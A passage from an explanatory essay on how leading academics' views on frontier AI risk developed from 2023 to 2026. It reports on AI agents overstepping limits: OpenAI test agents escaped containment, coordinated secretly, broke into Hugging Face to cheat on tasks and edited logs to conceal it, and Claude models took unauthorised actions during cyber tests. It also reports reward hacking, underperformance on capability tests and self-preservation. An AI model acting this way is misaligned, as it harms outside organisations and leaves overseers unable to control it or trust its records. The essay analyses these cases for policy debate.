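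The first full edition had a chapter on each of these two subjects, but the 2026 edition dropped both. It also dropped the separate chapters on bias, privacy and copyright, while keeping those on jobs, manipulation and criminal uses of AI. Bengio and colleagues explained that, after consulting extensively, they had decided to focus on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high and careful analysis is especially useful. They expected other assessments, including that of the new UN panel, to cover the broader concerns. This division of labour is reasonable if the UN panel does cover them, but the report now gives less attention to several of the present harms that the communiqué's signatories had wanted governments to address first.

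The UK government commissioned the report and provides much of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute, so the report's independence could be questioned. Bengio replied that the government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence and that the writers had full discretion over the content. His own views are another possible source of bias, since he has the final say on the wording. On the day of his appointment he said there had been "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023). However, the passages on loss of control are more cautious than his public statements, which suggests that he has not used the report to promote his own position.

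The interim edition excluded input from private companies to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel worked for Sony. Bengio then opened the review to companies, reasoning that they had driven recent advances in AI and also researched its risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of the first full edition, and OpenAI joined them for the second. The writers mark company research with an asterisk in the references, and in the first full edition they warned that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems. These measures help readers judge the evidence, but much of what the writers know about the newest models still comes from the companies that make them.

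Bengio himself conceded in the October 2025 update that AI was moving too quickly for a yearly publication to keep pace, with significant changes sometimes happening within weeks. He responded by issuing updates, which shortened the delay, but the first still came nine months after the full edition it updated.

The report does not yet have a permanent host. In early 2025 the UK government said it would keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international one. The mandate covered only a report before the next summit, and the 2024 rules only the interim and first full editions. Neither guarantees an edition for the Geneva summit in 2027, and it is unclear whether there will be one.

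## How the academics' views on frontier risk developed, December 2023 to December 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* could not recommend policy, but its contributors could do so elsewhere. Bengio and Stuart Russell asked for much the same rules throughout these three years. The evidence changed far more, above all in the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested broke into outside organisations' systems.

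### Stuart Russell's case for proof before release

Five weeks after the summit, Russell submitted written evidence to a US Senate forum on AI (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023). He based his argument on one principle, that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that a system is safe before they release it. He pointed out that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way.

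Russell conceded that "safe" was too vague for a legal requirement, so he proposed minimum red lines. Developers would have to prove that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, divulge classified national security information or defame real people. Any system that crossed one of these lines would have to be shut down immediately and withdrawn from the market. This would apply to every copy of an open-source model, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator switch it off. He called these conditions necessary but not sufficient for safety.

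Russell's own account of the technology shows why the comparison with aviation is strained. Engineers once built AI systems from parts they understood, and could usually predict how a change would affect the system. Developers now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can explain how the resulting systems work. Medicines are a closer comparison, since regulators often approve a drug based on its trial results, without a full explanation of how it works. But Russell asked for proofs, which are a stricter standard than trial results.

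Taken literally, Russell's rule on defamation would have kept every large language model off the market, because by his account such models were already inventing damaging claims about real people. He saw the pressure this put on developers as an advantage, since they would have to research how to make their systems predictable and controllable.

He also called present harms serious, listing biased decisions, manipulation by social media algorithms, disinformation and lost jobs. As an example of a cyberattack, he cited a demonstration at Bletchley Park, where a member of the UK's new AI Safety Institute showed a language model carrying out a phishing attack on a fictional Harvard student.

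### What the joint statements added

In October 2023 Bengio, Russell and other academics released the paper *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. *Science* published a revised version on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. By then it had 25 authors, who thought governments should take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical fields within the current decade or the next. In the University of Oxford's summary of their proposals, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, Russell called it "utterly reckless" to increase the capabilities of AI systems before anyone understood how to make them safe, and complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies.

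The paper's most useful proposal was rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability levels. Strict requirements would apply if progress is fast and relax if it slows. A government could adopt such rules without deciding whether Bengio or O'Sullivan was right about the future. But the rules would depend on reliable measurements of capability, and some models have scored below their actual ability on such tests.

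The authors also compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the FDA oversees several large industries, but their estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety also supports the complaint that safety received too little attention.

The IDAIS meetings that had begun at Ditchley Park continued in Beijing in March 2024, where the scientists set the red lines they had left undefined in 2023. They wanted to prohibit the development of systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, carry out cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed the proposal. The scientists then presented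 it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers.

Zeng signed the joint statements in Beijing and, that September, in Venice. At Bletchley Park his roundtable had asked for rigorous testing in secure conditions. In Beijing he went considerably further and endorsed outright bans on some kinds of system, although his signature does not show which parts of the statement mattered most to him.

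The Venice statement focused more on institutions. Its signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed international agreements on preparing for emergencies. They also wanted more research into verification, so that states could check developers' and each other's safety claims. Without verification, the Beijing red lines would depend largely on trust between rival governments.

In Shanghai in July 2025, with Russell among the participants, the group turned to deception. It stated that some existing systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". At Ditchley Park, the group had worried about future systems escaping human control. The Shanghai claim was also stronger than that of Bengio's report seven months later, which found only early signs of the relevant capabilities. The group again called for safety assurance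 from developers and for red lines that an international body could help verify.

The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, dealt mainly with misuse. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang all signed its declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They expected biological misuse to follow soon after, and presented cyberattacks as a warning of later dangers, including loss of control. Their priorities were to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and evaluate those models better.

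This forecast is easier to test than the Ditchley Park one, which gave only "the coming decades" as its timeframe, but the year it covers does not end until mid-2027. It is plausible, because the strongest models can already break into well-defended systems and open models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, puts the gap at three to six months and says users can sometimes remove the safeguards from open models.

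Russell's position in 2026 looks much the same as in 2023, when he had already named cyberattacks and biological weapons as growing risks. The London priorities are milder than his demand for proof before release, probably because a large group had to agree on them and not because he changed his mind.

### Yoshua Bengio's diagnosis and his alternative

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI away from commercial pressure. According to Fortune (2025), he founded it in response to evidence that frontier models were developing dangerous behaviour such as deception, hacking and self-preservation. It started with $30 million from philanthropic donors.

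LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate what is true and how uncertain it is, without trying to please people or pursue goals of its own. Bengio wants to use it first as a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' agents, and later as a basis for building agents. The second step looks harder because an agent has to pursue some goal to be useful, and Bengio blames goal-seeking for much of the misbehaviour he wants to prevent.

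Bengio set out his reasoning in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* on 11 September 2026, starting from the way developers train models. A model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. The people who wrote it were pursuing goals, so the model reproduces patterns that reflect those goals. Developers then train it by trial and error, rewarding correct answers, tasks completed with software tools, and responses that human raters approve of. This makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, and the finished model behaves as if it were still seeking those rewards.

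In Bengio's view, several kinds of misbehaviour follow from this. Models flatter because raters score flattery highly. A model may act to preserve itself without being asked, because staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal. Agents with overlapping goals benefit from communicating and cooperating. Bengio concluded that such behaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change the principles of their training. He presented these explanations as hypotheses, and they do not depend on AI systems having feelings or human-like intentions.

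Bengio also has a stake in this diagnosis, because it supports the case for LawZero. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany awarded the organisation CAN$300 million (US$216 million) five days after he published the essay. His stake does not make him wrong, and he was warning about loss of control well before he founded LawZero.

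The essay appeared in a month when Bengio made more public statements than usual. In his TIME article *AI Is at a Turning Point*, he described the summer's incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI (Bengio, 2026). He told AFP that in an extreme case AI could destroy humanity, and that even an attack that shut down a banking system would be very serious. On 23 September he addressed the UN Security Council.

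In his speech at the UN Security Council, Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He said that developers should have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to deploy, a requirement he had also wanted in 2023. At Chatham House he had treated registration of the largest models as a first step, but now he asked for licences, compulsory liability insurance, mandatory reporting of security incidents and international agreements.

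Bengio also rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He partly accepted that a company that slowed down alone might fall behind, since he told the Council not to count on companies slowing down voluntarily. He was still as alarmed on 24 November, when CBS News published *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

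His warning in 2023 that the systems due in 2024 could already be very dangerous was somewhat early. The report he chaired found in January 2025 that existing systems still lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and the serious incidents came the following year.

### The 2023 judgement on control, three years later

At Bletchley Park, Teo's roundtable thought the AI systems of 2023 were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, generally failed at long-term planning and could do little in the real world. These reasons no longer apply to the strongest systems of 2026.

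In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's employees had not told the agents to do this and did not know about it for several days. Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that the agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages within a week. About 700 of them took part in the break-in. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on their tasks, and they tried to edit their activity logs to make it look as if they had followed the rules.

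The agents acted without prompting, worked together for days and harmed a real company. The roundtable's description soon went out of date, though it may have been accurate for the models of 2023. The roundtable had also said there was too little evidence to rule out a threat from later models.

"Preview" is a fair word for the incident because it fell short of loss of control in the strict sense used in Bengio's 2026 report, where people can hardly regain control. OpenAI's staff failed to stop the agents for several days mainly because they did not know there was anything to stop.

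It also exposes a gap in Russell's 2023 proposal. Breaking into other computers was one of his red lines, but his basic rule applied before release, and the penalty he proposed was removal from the market. The Hugging Face break-in was driven mainly by a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, so a test before release would have come too late. Bengio's requirement that developers show a system is safe to train comes closer to covering such a case, as does the Ditchley Park statement's call for checks during training.

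### Bengio's account and the developers' own reports

Bengio told the Security Council that agents from leading companies had acted "against instructions", escaped containment to cheat, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to hide what they had done. All of this fits the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to give up. This agrees well with Bengio's explanation.

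His description fits Anthropic's cases less well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They were trying to do the exercise they had been given, so "against instructions" is misleading here. Anthropic found that each incident involved only one Claude model, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence, and that in some cases the model tried to stop the task.

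But the error does not fully explain the models' behavior. When Anthropic changed the record of one incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

Anthropic's searches also show how easily a developer can miss such events. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed the fourth, because it left out a set of tests that turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. This result is reassuring, but it does not give a rate of misbehaviour, because most of those transcripts may have come from settings where a model could not have done any damage. Anthropic also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the larger search had flagged.

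A smaller test by the UK government's AI Security Institute gave a more worrying result. The institute set Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off, so this proportion is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that both companies' agents took unauthorised actions in the British evaluation.

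Bengio's phrase "against instructions" better fits the milder cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

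Bengio was therefore right that agents from more than one company had acted in dangerous and unauthorised ways. But his speech did not clearly distinguish the cases, and a listener could easily have concluded that several companies' agents had conspired and hidden what they had done. The detailed evidence of conspiracy and concealment comes from the Hugging Face incident.

### How much danger the incidents indicate

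The best outside check on the larger risk comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called their review relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report.

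Their judgement weakens Bengio's claim that the dangers are "imminent", but it gives little reassurance about later models, because if limited capability is the main protection, that protection weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, adds a reason to expect improvement. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

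### Scepticism, present harms and company power

O'Sullivan remained unconvinced by the excitement about AI, and in November 2025 he told nearly 300 guests at a business event that optimism had turned into over-hyping, according to University College Cork's *AI optimism has turned into an over-hyping of the technology* (2025). He said generative AI systems are at their core text predictors that do not understand what they produce, lack common sense and often make false statements. It has not been established that he was Cork's delegate at Bletchley Park.

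His warning about false statements was sensible advice for companies deciding what to buy. It is a weak argument against the risk of losing control of AI, because an agent that breaks into a company's systems does the same damage whether or not it understands what it is doing. Russell had also stressed that language models imitate human text and invent facts, and he concluded that they needed stricter control.

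Few of the academics who put present harms first in 2023 signed the IDAIS statements. Schaake, Nelson, Raji, François and Margetts did not sign in Beijing or Venice. This is weak evidence about their views, because the signatories were people who took part in the meetings, and Schaake, Nelson and Margetts continued to advise Bengio's report through its 2026 edition.

The events of 2026 strengthened one of the communiqué's main arguments, that companies should not judge their own products. Much of the detail about the break-ins comes from the companies whose models carried them out. Anthropic could also veto or redact METR's October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. METR had much wider access to private data for its November review, but Anthropic could still redact non-public information.

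Academics worried about extreme risks had also moved closer to the communiqué's position on power. In 2024 Philip Torr, an Oxford engineering professor and co-author of the *Science* paper, said that one of the biggest immediate risks was that governments and industry would use AI to control society. He is not known to have attended the summit. In his speech to the Security Council, Bengio objected that a small group in a handful of countries was making decisions that affect everyone, and asked for scientific independence from the companies.

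He did not mention discrimination, privacy or unfair decisions about benefits, and his proposed licences would apply only to frontier systems. His call for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them could cover other systems too. But if governments count only cyberattacks and escaped agents as incidents, the reports will leave out harm caused by a welfare office's faulty software.
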